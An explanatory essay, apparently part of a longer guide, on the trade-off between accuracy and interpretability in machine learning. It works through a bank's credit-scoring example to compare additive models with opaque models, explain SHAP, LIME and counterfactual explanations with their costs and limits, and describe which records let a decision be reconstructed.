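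Complex models do better when a nearly perfect model exists. Dziugaite and colleagues explain that the estimation error can then shrink in inverse proportion to the number of examples rather than to its square root, which may outweigh the advantage of simplicity. A nearly perfect model is plausible for detecting pedestrians, since a clear photograph usually shows whether one is there, but not for predicting loan defaults, because people lose jobs and fall ill after they borrow.

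Learning an interpretable model can also take more computing time. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a rule with three alternatives, such as "refuse if A and B, or C and D, or E and F". No known method reliably learns short rules of this kind from data in a reasonable time when there are many factors. A computer can quickly learn an equivalent rule written as a long list of conditions. With 20 yes-or-no factors, it would choose these conditions from up to 64,000 candidates, and few people could follow the resulting list.

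### Many models of nearly equal accuracy

Breiman, despite his preference for complex methods, also supplied the idea behind the best-known argument for simple ones. Someone who chooses 5 of 30 factors for a linear model has 142,506 possible selections, and many of them may predict about equally well while telling different stories about the data. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. The "Rashomon set" contains every model whose error rate is within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the best:

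$$\mathcal{R}(\varepsilon) = \{h \in \mathcal{H} : R(h) \le R^*(\mathcal{H}) + \varepsilon\}$$

If the best model is wrong in 8% of cases and the bank tolerates half a percentage point more, the set includes every model that is wrong in at most 8.5%. The argument is that a large and varied set probably contains a simple model, so it is worth looking for one. Rudin's example is a model of three rules that uses only a person's age and number of past crimes and predicts new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS.

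Some large sets of accurate models contain no simple model. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) locates the trade-off in cases where none of the accurate models is interpretable. The number of accurate models can also be misleading. Swapping two units in a layer of a neural network, along with their weights, reorders the list of weights without changing what the network computes, so even billions of such copies would not make a simple alternative more likely. Even where a good simple model exists, finding it may take too long.

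A large Rashomon set can make a decision harder to justify. Two models that are each wrong about 10% of applicants can disagree about as many as 20% of them. The bank's choice between equally accurate models then determines whether those applicants get a loan, and anyone refused may reasonably ask why the bank chose that model.

### Additive models

The most promising simple models are often generalised additive models. Such a model gives each factor its own curve and adds up the results:

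$$f(x) = g_1(x_1) + g_2(x_2) + \dots + g_k(x_k)$$

For a yes-or-no question, the model then converts the sum into a probability, as logistic regression does. The points table is an additive model with step-shaped curves. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) classes scoring systems as a special case of linear models, which are a special case of additive ones. A more flexible version might replace the three bands for debt with a curve that stays nearly flat up to 40% of the credit limit and then falls steeply. The loan officer could still see from each curve what it contributed to an applicant's score.

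Additive models are less suitable when the effect of one factor depends on another. A late payment might mean little for a customer with a ten-year record but a great deal for a new one, and a sum of separate curves cannot express that. Developers can add a term for the pair and show it as a coloured grid. But 20 factors form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and nobody can draw a readable picture of a group of three. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) finds that the interpretability of additive models reduces their performance on datasets dominated by complicated interactions, though they remain competitive with neural networks on tables of data, particularly small ones.

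Additive models can also be harder to interpret than they look. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) argues for caution in calling them interpretable, because different sets of curves can produce the same predictions. Suppose that in a bank's records, card debt and total debt always rise and fall together. The model could take 20 points off for the first, 20 for the second, or 10 for each, without changing any score. A refused borrower would get a different reason from each version of the model, and each reason would match that version's calculation.

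### Comparisons on tables of data

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, tested seven kinds of additive model against seven common machine-learning models on 20 datasets. To compare them fairly, they searched widely for each model's best settings, using 68,500 runs, or about 245 per model per dataset on average. They found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Nobody can therefore assume that a model is less accurate because it is interpretable, though this doesn't mean that every additive model matched every opaque one.

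Researchers at the business school INSEAD and the University of Antwerp compared opaque models with simpler ones on nearly 100 classification datasets, in areas such as medical diagnosis and bankruptcy. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?*, they could use a more explainable model without losing accuracy on almost 70% of the datasets, which leaves a loss on roughly 30%. They found that simple methods tend to do well when data are noisy. This is consistent with theory, because noisy data contain more coincidences for a flexible model to fit.

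Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, reviewed 143 papers covering 430 datasets. By the papers' own conclusions, the neural network was better on 27% of the datasets, the additive model was better on 19%, and the two were equal on 9%, with no clear conclusion on the rest. Doohan and colleagues also analysed the reported scores and found that neither model was consistently better. Networks tended to do better with more data and more factors, but their advantage narrowed over the years.

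Most of these networks were tiny. Among the papers that gave enough detail, the median network had 21 adjustable numbers beyond its input layer, compared with more than 4,000 in the small credit network described at the start. The median dataset had about 1,400 rows and seven factors. The review also leaves out gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* notes that these generally beat deep networks on data in tables. A bank with a million past loans therefore can't conclude much from the review about its own case.

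Other comparisons do find a gap. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of 16 drug-research tasks in which random forests beat the main interpretable model by an average of just under five percentage points. The authors consider this a limited loss, but a five-point drop in accuracy across 100,000 loan applications would mean 5,000 more wrong decisions.

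Percentages of "predictive power" need similar care. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites the statistician David Hand's finding that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. If approving everyone is right 80% of the time and a complex model is right 90% of the time, a simple model that achieves 90% of that improvement is right 89% of the time. The remaining percentage point may matter a little or a lot, depending on the consequences of each mistake.

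The accuracy a bank gives up also depends on which interpretable model it tries. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods with each other on 216 datasets. The differences were large when the task was to predict a quantity, such as a price. The explainable boosting machine, an additive model that builds its curves from many small trees, did best, closely followed by a method that searches for a short mathematical formula. Ordinary linear models came near the bottom, so a comparison that included no other interpretable models would overstate the accuracy lost by choosing one.

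For yes-or-no decisions such as loans, Billa and colleagues found no stable ranking of methods beyond a slight lead for the boosting machine. Features of the data, such as its size or the balance between the two outcomes, did not reliably predict which method would perform best, so a bank has to try several. One method that searches for the smallest accurate decision tree produced smaller trees than the ordinary method with similar accuracy, but took about 100 times as long to train. The longer training does not slow down individual decisions.

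Newer opaque models may reduce the advantage that simple models have had on small datasets. Developers train tabular foundation models such as TabPFN and TabICL in advance on huge numbers of artificial tables. The models can then take a bank's past loans as input and predict new cases without the usual training. The advance training supplies some of the information a small dataset lacks, so it could reduce the estimation error that has favored simple models. In a benchmark by the research firm AIMultiple, these models were consistently among the best on small and medium datasets, while XGBoost, a version of gradient-boosted trees, had a small lead on large numerical ones. This industry benchmark did not test how much accuracy developers lose by requiring interpretability. The small bank in the invented example should try one of these models before it concludes that its points table loses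 no accuracy.

### Whether people understand the simpler model

All these comparisons assume that people understand models classed as interpretable. In 2022 Bell and colleagues tested this for two public-policy problems, using tasks such as predicting a model's output or naming its most important factor. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* reports that they found no direct trade-off between a model's accuracy and how well people understood it, nor did they find that interpretable models were inherently easier to understand. One possible reason is that more information about a model can confuse people, much as it distracted the participants who overlooked large errors in apartment prices.

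*Research paper published in IJIM*, a University of Magdeburg note on another user study, also warns that a model's form doesn't guarantee that end users can understand it. The researchers found that algorithms fall into three groups that differ in explainability and somewhat in performance, rather than along the continuous curve in DARPA's chart.

These results weaken the case for giving up accuracy so that a loan officer can understand each decision. They matter less for a court or an auditor, who may have weeks to study the model and an expert to help. With a readable model, an auditor also doesn't have to question whether a separate explanation is faithful to it. Whether a loss of accuracy is worth accepting can therefore depend on who needs to understand the model.

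### Images, speech and language

A computer receives a photograph as millions of numbers that record the colour and brightness of its pixels. Nobody could write a useful points table for these numbers, because a pedestrian may appear anywhere in the picture and no single pixel shows whether one is there. Sound recordings pose the same problem. INSEAD Knowledge lists face recognition, self-driving cars and ChatGPT among the cases where an opaque model may be the only feasible choice.

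Rudin replies that developers can build some forms of interpretability into image models without losing accuracy. In 2019 she, Chen and colleagues published a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a new photograph, such as the head, with parts of photographs it was trained on. It was about as accurate as similar networks that were not built to be interpretable. But in 2021 Hoffmann and colleagues showed that such a network can treat two patches as similar when a person sees no resemblance, in which case the user knows which patches the network compared but not why it matched them.

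In 2020, Koh and colleagues presented a network that first estimates named features, such as the colour of a wing or the narrowing of a knee joint, and bases its final answer only on those. A doctor who sees that the network got a feature wrong can correct it and get a new answer. The network's accuracy was competitive with that of ordinary networks. However, developers need training images labelled with all these features, and the step from pixels to features remains opaque.

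A text model can count words and ignore their order. *Learning Interpretable Text Signals for Structured Responses* (2026) predicts star ratings by sorting the words of reviews into a small number of topics and estimating how each topic relates to the rating. It learns the topics and the ratings together, so the topics are both readable and useful for prediction. A shop could see, for example, that reviews mostly about late deliveries tend to get two stars. But a model that only counts words can't tell "good, not expensive" from "expensive, not good".

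In March 2025, Atrey and colleagues compared interpretable and opaque models on the same kind of task. Performance generally improved as interpretability fell, though not at every step, and in some cases the interpretable model was the better choice. This result is closer to DARPA's chart than most results for tabular data are, perhaps because much of a review's meaning depends on how its words combine.

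Predicting stars is also far easier than writing a letter or answering a legal question, and no model that a person can read does those things as well as the leading language models. In 2025 Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models in which nearly all the connections were set to zero, leaving parts that researchers could trace for simple tasks, such as closing a quotation mark correctly. They estimated that such models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of similar ability. Here interpretability costs far more than a few points of accuracy, since at that price the more difficult tasks are out of reach. (Language models can also write out their reasoning, but that text doesn't make the model itself interpretable.)

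Many organisations can use an opaque model only to extract facts from the raw material. A bank might use a language model to find the monthly income on a payslip, then use a points table to decide on the loan. The loan officer can't follow how the model found the figure, but she can check it against the payslip. This works as long as a person can verify the facts that matter, which is much harder for an early tumour than for an income.

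### Measuring the gap for one system

A bank that wants to measure the accuracy gap between interpretable and opaque models on its own loans should build the models on older loans and keep the most recent ones for the final test. It should give every model the same records and tune each with equal effort, for example by trying the same number of settings. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* recommends starting with simple models and using additive models as a step towards more complex methods. The opaque models should include gradient-boosted trees, since a neural network alone may be too weak a comparison.

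The bank should then run the best model of each kind on the same test loans and count the cases where only one of them was right. If the opaque model alone was right in $b$ cases and the interpretable model alone in $c$ cases, out of $n$, then the gap $d$ and its standard error are

$$d = \frac{b - c}{n}, \qquad SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b - c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose that $n$ is 10,000, $b$ is 300 and $c$ is 250. The gap is 0.5 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval ($d \pm 1.96\,SE$) runs from about 0.04 to 0.96. Over 100,000 applications, the opaque model would make about 500 fewer wrong decisions, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 40 to 960. If the bank had treated the two accuracy rates as coming from different loans, the interval would have run from about −0.3 to 1.3, which includes zero, so the bank could not have told which model was better.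 The interval also accounts only for chance in which loans ended up in the test, so the bank should train each model several times on different samples to see how much the gap varies.

The 500 decisions still have to be sorted by kind. In this invented example, each wrong approval costs the bank €5,000 and each wrong refusal €500 in lost profit:

| Per 100,000 applications | Wrong approvals | Wrong refusals | All errors | Cost to the bank |
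|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque model | 3,000 | 7,000 | 10,000 | €18.5 million |
| Interpretable model | 2,900 | 7,600 | 10,500 | €18.3 million |

The interpretable model makes 500 more mistakes but costs the bank €200,000 less. However, it refuses loans to 600 more people who would have repaid. Comparing accuracy alone would have hidden both the saving and the additional refusals. The bank should also check whether those refusals fall mainly on one group of applicants.

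Comparisons commonly go wrong because the models are tuned unequally. According to Billa and colleagues, an earlier study found that a new additive model beat the explainable boosting machine, but the study had not allowed the boosting machine any interactions between factors. When they searched a wider range of settings, the boosting machine was often ahead. Doohan and colleagues found that about three quarters of the otherwise unexplained variation in relative prediction error was between papers, not between datasets within a paper. Researchers' unreported choices may account for much of that variation between papers. A vendor's claim that its opaque model beats logistic regression by three points is therefore weak evidence unless the vendor explains how much effort it put into the logistic regression.

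Developers can also make the opposite mistake by adding hundreds of combined factors to a linear model, which often makes it more accurate but too large to read. Before comparing accuracy, the bank should decide how many factors, curves or rules its readers can handle, and test that limit with some of those readers.

Lenders never learn whether the applicants they refused would have repaid, so they can test models only on loans they granted. The measured accuracy gap may therefore be wrong for refused applicants, who most need an explanation, and tuning the models cannot fix this. A bank can reduce the uncertainty by approving a small random sample of borderline applicants and tracking their payments.

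If loan officers review the output, the bank should also check whether the opaque model's half-point lead carries over to their final decisions. The recruiters in Buijsman's example did worse with the more accurate AI.

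## Producing an explanation as the decision is made

If the bank doesn't want to lose the opaque model's better performance, it can keep the model and compute a separate explanation alongside each decision. This takes extra computing time, and the explanation may misrepresent how the model works. The best-known methods assign each factor a share of the prediction, approximate the model's behavior on cases close to the one being decided, or search for a change that would have reversed the decision.

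### Dividing a prediction among the factors

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a team's winnings among players who had contributed unequally. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applied his solution to machine learning under the name SHAP. SHAP treats the factors as players and divides among them the gap between the model's output for an applicant and its average output.

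Suppose a neural network predicts an applicant's risk of default from his debt and his missed payments. With neither factor known, the prediction is the average risk, 10%. It is 25% with his debt alone, 30% with his missed payments alone, and 55% with both. How much each factor adds depends on which one the bank reveals first:

| Order | Debt adds | Missed payments add |
|---|---|---|
| Debt first | 15 points (10% to 25%) | 30 points (25% to 55%) |
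| Missed payments first | 25 points (30% to 55%) | 20 points (10% to 30%) |
| **Average** | **20 points** | **25 points** |

The averages are the Shapley values, and they add up to the 45-point rise. For any number of factors, the value of factor $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all factors, $S$ is a group of factors already revealed, and $v(S)$ is the prediction when the bank knows only those factors. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the factors in $S$ come before $i$. With two factors, this share is always one half.

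Lundberg and Lee showed that Shapley values are the only way of adding up contributions that has three properties. The values sum to the model's output, a missing factor gets a value of zero, and a factor's value never falls when the model changes to give that factor more weight in every combination of factors.

Most models can't run with the debt missing, so the software fills it in with values from other people's records, called the background data, and averages the outputs. For the points table, each Shapley value is the applicant's points on a factor minus the average points for that factor in the background data. The commentary on Regulation B allows comparison with people who narrowly passed or with all applicants. Both comparisons produce Shapley values, but with different background data, which is why the reasons for the man who scored 70 came out in a different order.

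The bank also has to choose whether to fill the gap from everyone's records or only from the records of people who resemble the applicant in the factors already revealed. Suppose a model uses only total debt and predicts a 30% risk if it is high and a 10% risk if it is low. Half the customers have high total debt, and the same half have high card debt. An applicant with both has a predicted risk 10 points above the average of 20%. Filling the gap from everyone's records assigns all 10 points to total debt. Filling it from similar people's records assigns 5 points to each, although the model never uses card debt. A lender that must name the factors it scored should choose the first version. The choice also matters for TreeSHAP, a fast way to compute Shapley values for models built from decision trees. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), its two versions give different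 values whenever factors are correlated.

### Imitating the model near one case

LIME, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, is the local approximation described at the start. The software makes many altered copies of the applicant's data, runs the opaque model on each, and gives more weight to the copies that are closest to the original. It then fits a simple model to these outputs, usually a linear one, and presents its weights as the explanation. In symbols, it looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises

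$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl[f(z) - g(z)\bigr]^2 + \Omega(g)$$

where $f$ is the opaque model, $z$ an altered copy, $\pi_x(z)$ its closeness to the applicant $x$, and $\Omega(g)$ a penalty for complexity.

No mathematical rule sets how close the copies must be to the applicant, and the choice can change the explanation. For example, a model might predict a 10% risk for anyone whose debt is up to 60% of their credit limits and 30% for anyone above that. If the applicant is at 65% and the copies range from 62% to 68%, every output is 30%, and the linear model gives debt no weight. If the copies range from 40% to 90%, it gives debt a large weight. Lundberg and Lee object that LIME's usual settings are rules of thumb and can produce weights inconsistent with the model's output. They derived settings that make the same procedure produce Shapley values, and called the result Kernel SHAP.

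### Finding a change that would have reversed the decision

A counterfactual explanation has the form "you would have been approved if you had worked for at least five years", to adapt an example from Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024), in *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* With a points table, the applicant can find such a change himself. With an opaque model, the software has to search for one by running the model on altered data. Ideally it finds the smallest change $v$ that reverses the decision $c$:

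$$\min_{v}\ \lVert v \rVert \quad \text{such that} \quad c(x+v) \neq c(x)$$

Someone has to define "smallest", since there is no formula for deciding whether an extra €1,000 of income is a bigger change than an extra year in a job. The developer should also exclude changes that nobody can make, such as being younger or undoing a late payment.

Practical software rarely guarantees that it has found the smallest change that would alter the decision. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) explain in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* that such software usually stops at a nearby case with a different outcome, which they call a weak counterfactual. A strong counterfactual comes with proof that no smaller change would have worked, so the applicant also learns that everyone closer to him than that case gets the same decision he did.

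### How long the computing takes

The number of combinations in the Shapley formula doubles with each added factor. Two factors have 4 combinations, 20 have about a million, and 30 have more than a billion. At one millisecond per combination, the calculation takes about 17 minutes for 20 factors and 12 days for 30. Averaging over 100 background records would take 100 times as long.

Kernel SHAP saves time by trying only a sample of combinations. TreeSHAP gets exact values by following the branches of each tree instead of trying every combination. Its running time grows with $T \times L \times D^2$, where $T$ is the number of trees, $L$ the number of leaves and $D$ the depth, so deep trees are slow to explain. *Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems* (2026) describes TreeSHAP as close to a default choice for fraud models built with XGBoost.

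The time needed to produce explanations varies widely. Tolay (2026), in *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, trained several models to detect attacks on networks of connected devices, then ran TreeSHAP on 5,000 cases. TreeSHAP took 1.471 seconds for XGBoost and 700.759 seconds for a random forest, probably in part because forests tend to grow deeper trees. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) timed TreeSHAP and a faster variant, Linear TreeSHAP, on five text-classification tasks, and presented a method that was two to four times faster still.

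| Method | Models explained | Average time per case | Under 200 milliseconds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TreeSHAP | XGBoost (Tolay) | 0.3 milliseconds | Yes |
| TreeSHAP | Random forest (Tolay) | 140 milliseconds | Yes |
| TreeSHAP | Five text models (*QuadraSHAP*) | 27 to 1,707 milliseconds | On two of five |
| Linear TreeSHAP | Five text models (*QuadraSHAP*) | 7 to 87 milliseconds | Yes |

The 200-millisecond budget for checking a card payment comes from *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026). The paper puts the time for SHAP at under 50 milliseconds and for a counterfactual at about 100. It recommends computing SHAP for every payment, but counterfactuals only for blocked payments that a customer disputes or an analyst reviews. Tolay's averages come from processing thousands of cases in one batch, so a single payment could take longer. The fraud check itself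 also needs part of the budget, and the random forest's 140-millisecond explanation would leave 60 milliseconds for that and everything else.

Even if the system produces an explanation within the 200-millisecond limit, nobody can read it before the payment goes through or fails. The bank gains a stored explanation that an analyst can open when the customer phones, but it could compute most of these explanations later if it keeps the inputs and the model.

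The amount of background data can affect the time needed for an explanation more than the model does. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) reports that explaining the whole of one widely used fraud dataset with 100 background records takes 177 seconds on an ordinary processor and 11 on a graphics processor. The time grows in proportion to the number of background records. With a large background set, the standard SHAP software takes several days on the same data, according to *WOODELF-HD* (2026).

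Credit scoring allows much more time for an explanation. Even the longest average time in the table is about 1% of the 2.4 minutes that the loan officer has for each refusal on a busy day. An overnight batch allows even more time. The bank can therefore largely ignore speed and choose its method by how trustworthy the result is.

Computing time is a serious obstacle in a car. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, found that Kernel SHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 runs of the model to match their own method's accuracy on three datasets of news articles, census records and company accounts. If a car's software took 10 milliseconds to process a camera image, 1,200 runs one after another would take 12 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h would travel about 167 metres. Parallel processors would shorten this, but an image might well need more runs than a table of data.

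FastSHAP, a method by Jethani and colleagues, trains a second neural network to estimate the Shapley values, so each explanation takes a single run of that network. Most of the computing then happens before the system goes into use. But the second network is also opaque, and the developer has to retrain it when the model it explains changes. Faster explanations help little in emergency braking, since the driver couldn't use them and engineers can compute them afterwards from saved sensor data. Fresz and colleagues note that where time is not critical, a method may run for hours on a server.

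A system can also explain only some of its decisions. Tolay tested rules for selecting which cases to explain, such as those where the model was uncertain. On test data with equal numbers of attacks and harmless messages, the rules selected about 90% of the attacks the model missed and saved 28% to 32% of the computing. The savings were much smaller when most of the traffic was attacks, as in the original data. Such a rule suits a security team looking for missed attacks, but not a lender, who must give reasons to every refused applicant.

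### What an explanation reveals about the model

A correctly computed explanation may still reveal very little. Günther and colleagues give the example of an "explanation" that repeats the output, as if the bank told the applicant that his risk is 55% because the model calculated 55%. This matches the model perfectly but is useless, so they ask whether an explanation narrows down what the model could be.

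Imagine every model that the bank might be using. The output of 55% rules out those that would have given this applicant another figure. The explanation, 20 points for debt and 25 for missed payments, rules out some more. Let $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$ be the models left after the output, and $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$ those left after the explanation as well. Günther and colleagues call the explanation informative if

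$$R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}) < R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}})$$

where $R_n$, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well the models in a set can fit $n$ cases with random labels. If the remaining models can fit random labels as well as before, the applicant has learned nothing that helps him predict how the bank's model treats anyone else.

They prove that SHAP is uninformative in this sense for decision trees of unlimited depth. An applicant's Shapley values depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for people who match him exactly on at least one factor. A deep enough tree can keep all of these fixed and still give almost everyone else any output. They prove similar results for weak counterfactuals and for explanations based on the model's gradient, which is the change in output when each factor changes slightly. LIME approximates this gradient.

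The explanations become informative if someone guarantees that the model is simple, for example that its trees have a limited depth. It also helps to guarantee that the explanation changes only slowly within a stated distance of the applicant. Günther and colleagues conclude that without any such guarantee, nobody can deduce anything tangible about the model from the explanation. They find it hard to imagine that these methods, in their current form, are appropriate for audits or for high-risk uses under the AI Act.

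This result is about the model and doesn't make the figures for one applicant false. An applicant who learns that he would have been approved with €3,000 less debt knows something true and useful, even if he can't tell how the bank treats his neighbour. Günther and colleagues reply that methods such as SHAP and LIME work by testing the model on other cases, so it is fair to expect them to reveal something about those cases.

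Every real model also has a limited depth, so the theorem about unlimited trees does not strictly apply to it. But that limit may be too high to make explanations informative. An XGBoost model with 500 trees of depth six is equivalent to a single tree of up to 3,000 levels. The theory determines whether an explanation is informative but not how informative it is, and Günther and colleagues say the next step is to measure this. A bank that wants to show a court that its model treats ethnic groups alike therefore has to compare the model's decisions for those groups. A hundred SHAP explanations without ethnicity among the leading factors would not show this.

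### When methods disagree

Günther and colleagues cite research from 2022 in which different methods gave widely different explanations, and other work in which developers manipulated explanations to hide what a model did. Fresz and colleagues say that methods based on random samples, such as LIME, can explain the same decision differently when run twice. They suggest using several methods, because agreement may be a sign that the explanations are correct. If the methods disagree, there is no established way to decide between them.

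Some disagreement between methods is harmless because they explain different things. In the two-factor example, SHAP ranks missed payments first, with 25 points to debt's 20. A counterfactual would probably name the debt, since the applicant can reduce it but can't undo a missed payment. The bank could give him both explanations. The bank has a problem if two methods disagree about the same quantity, for instance if one finds that debt raised his risk and the other finds that debt lowered it.

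Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, argues that post-hoc explanations can't support a challenge to a decision, because someone who disputes a LIME or SHAP explanation is disputing an approximation with no formal relationship to the model. This reasonably describes LIME, which fits a second model. But it is too strong for exact Shapley values, which are averages of the model's own outputs, and for counterfactuals, which anyone with access to the model can verify by running it on the altered data.

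### "Insincere-by-design"

Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, object that LIME, SHAP and similar methods produce explanations that are "insincere-by-design". They compare these methods to a court clerk answering a prisoner who asks why the judge denied him parole. The clerk looks through the morning's cases and notices that everyone who got parole had earned a high-school equivalency diploma in prison. The prisoner had not, so the clerk tells him that this was the reason. The pattern is real, but the clerk does not know whether the judge cared about diplomas. If everyone granted parole had worn a blue T-shirt, an explanation based on T-shirts would have fitted the morning's cases equally well.

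Their main example is an invented law school that admits students based on their college grades and an admission test. On data for 150 made-up students, a linear model makes nine mistakes and a neural network makes six. The school uses the network and explains its decisions with a straight line that approximates the network. The line fits well for applicants near the middle, but someone with a test score of 175 would conclude from it that a grade average of about 3.0 is enough, when the network requires about 3.4. She could spend a year preparing and be refused again. The school could draw a different line for each applicant, but then two refused applicants who compared their explanations would find that the school had described two different rules.

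The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has argued that an explanation need not give the actual cause. In her view, a bank justifies refusing a loan if it can point to legitimate grounds that fit the facts, such as a low income. Brożek and colleagues hold much the same view. Babic and Cohen respond with the example of a man whose date turns him down, saying it is because he is under six feet tall. He later sees the same person with someone who is five foot eight. It would not console him that height is a permissible reason, because he asked for the real one. If a clerk has to explain a judge's refusal and nobody knows the reason, Babic and Cohen would prefer the clerk to admit this and add that the decision is defensible on several grounds.

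The comparison with the clerk is unfair in one respect. The clerk can only look for patterns in past decisions, whereas the software can run the model again with one factor changed. If the model ignored T-shirts, changing the shirt would not change the output. Different lines for different applicants can also be faithful to the model, because the network's dividing line is curved and the grades needed depend on the test score. The example of the student with 175 is a stronger objection, because it shows that a faithful local explanation can be bad advice for someone who has to change a lot.

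Defenders of added explanations point to their practical uses. Lundberg and Lee say these explanations can offer insight into how to improve a model, and Fresz and colleagues say that comparing several methods can help people spot errors. An engineer who sees that a credit model relies heavily on the application number has found a likely fault. Unlike a refused applicant, she can test this by removing the number and retraining the model, so a misleading explanation would waste only an afternoon.

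Defenders also say that explanations can tell people what to change. This is most true of counterfactuals, which their inventors designed to give practical advice without disclosing the model's workings. Even these can mislead. An irregular model might approve the applicant when his debt is 48% of his credit limits but refuse him again at 45%, so the bank should check that reducing his debt further wouldn't lead to another refusal. It should also tell him how long the advice will hold, because a new model may apply a different rule by the time he reapplies.

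### Testing an explanation before relying on it

A bank can test its explanation method on a sample of past decisions, including many close to the line between approval and refusal:

| Test | What the bank does | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Runs the method several times on the same case | Too few random samples |
| Sum | Adds up the Shapley values | Numerical errors |
| Known model | Explains a model it can read, such as the points table | Wrong settings or a faulty program |
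| Stability | Changes the data slightly without changing the decision | An explanation that holds only for this exact case |
| Intervention | Changes the factors named and runs the model again | Factors that did not drive the output |

The sum test can reveal large errors, such as those of the standard SHAP software, which reached about a billion in *QuadraSHAP*'s tests on trees 100 levels deep. But a correct sum doesn't prove that the parts are right. FastSHAP can spread any shortfall equally over the factors. If it first estimated 30 points for debt and 5 for missed payments, it would add 5 to each. The results, 35 and 10, sum to the correct 45, but the true values are 20 and 25.

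Testing an explanation method on a model whose workings are known is only a first step. SHAP recovers the parts of an additive model, and LIME can recover the weights of a linear one, but Günther and colleagues point out that such guarantees don't extend to the complex models that people most need explained.

To test stability, Tolay altered some of the inputs slightly and kept only the changes that left the prediction the same and moved the model's confidence by at most 0.05. On this one dataset, the random forest's explanations were the most stable overall. XGBoost's explanations took a tiny fraction of the time and kept the factors in a similar order, but their leading factors changed more often, which would matter to a lender that must state the principal reasons for a refusal.

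In the intervention test, replacing the applicant's debt with the debts of typical applicants lowers his predicted risk from 55% to 30%, a drop of 25 points, although the Shapley value of debt is 20. Replacing his missed payments lowers it by 30 points, compared with a Shapley value of 25. The Shapley values are still correct. They differ from the test results because a Shapley value averages a factor's effect over all the orders in which the factors can be revealed, while the test measures its effect when it is revealed last. For the same reason, the bank shouldn't tell him that clearing his debt would cut his risk by 20 points. If he wants to know what would happen, the bank should run the model on the new figures.

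Fresz and colleagues note that experts disagree on how best to evaluate explanations and that different tests can contradict each other. Passing all five tests therefore doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful, but failing one is a good reason to withhold it. The tests also can't show whether the loan officer makes better decisions with the explanation, which requires an experiment with people.

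### Saving the values at once

An explanation that passes these tests can still be impossible to reproduce later. Random sampling may give different values, and the bank may have replaced the model or updated the background data. The choice of comparison group also matters. The bank may have originally explained the man's score of 70 by comparing him with people who narrowly passed, which made his debt the first reason. If an employee recomputes the explanation two years later by comparing him with all applicants, late payments come first, and a court could take that for a new reason invented for the lawsuit.

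The bank should therefore save the values when it computes them, together with the method and its settings, the model version and the background data. For 20 factors at eight bytes each, the values for a million decisions take up 160 megabytes, and the bank has to store each set of background data only once. The saved values show what the bank told the applicant or the loan officer at the time, though saving them doesn't make them faithful. Fresz and colleagues add that if an explanation is ambiguous, the organisation may also need to record how the person who decided interpreted it. For example, a loan officer might misread a correct figure such as "debt: 20 points" as a promise about what repayment would achieve, and the bank couldn't detect this from the figure alone.

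## Keeping a record from which a decision can be reconstructed

If the refused applicant sues two years later, the bank will need the saved explanation values, along with records showing which figures it received about him, how the model turned them into a score, and what the loan officer did with the result. How much it should store depends on how thoroughly someone may later want to reconstruct the decision.

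### Three strengths of reconstruction

The least demanding kind of reconstruction establishes what happened and in what order. A hospital investigating a death might find that the sepsis alarm sounded at 02:10, and that a nurse opened the screen at 02:14 and dismissed the alarm a minute later. Investigators need the inputs, the output, the human actions and the times, but not the model. This is often enough, because many disputes are about what people knew and did.

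Replaying a decision is more demanding. Engineers need a working copy of the model, not just its version number, and the code that turned the raw data into the model's inputs. If the software makes random choices, they also need the seed, the number from which a computer generates its "random" numbers. If the replay doesn't produce the stored output, something in the record is wrong or missing.

The most demanding kind is rerunning the model with one input changed, such as the car's camera image without the shadow. To learn whether the crash would still have happened, an investigator also needs a simulator, because a car that doesn't brake is somewhere else a second later, and its cameras record different images.

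| What to store | Sequence of events | Replay | Run with a changed input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs as received | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Output | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Human action and times | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Processing code | Not needed | Needed | Needed |
| Model and thresholds | Version numbers | Working copy | Working copy |
| Random seeds | Not needed | Needed if software uses chance | Needed if software uses chance |
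| Explanation values | Needed if anyone saw them | Not needed | Not needed |
| Simulator | Not needed | Not needed | Needed if the output affects later inputs |

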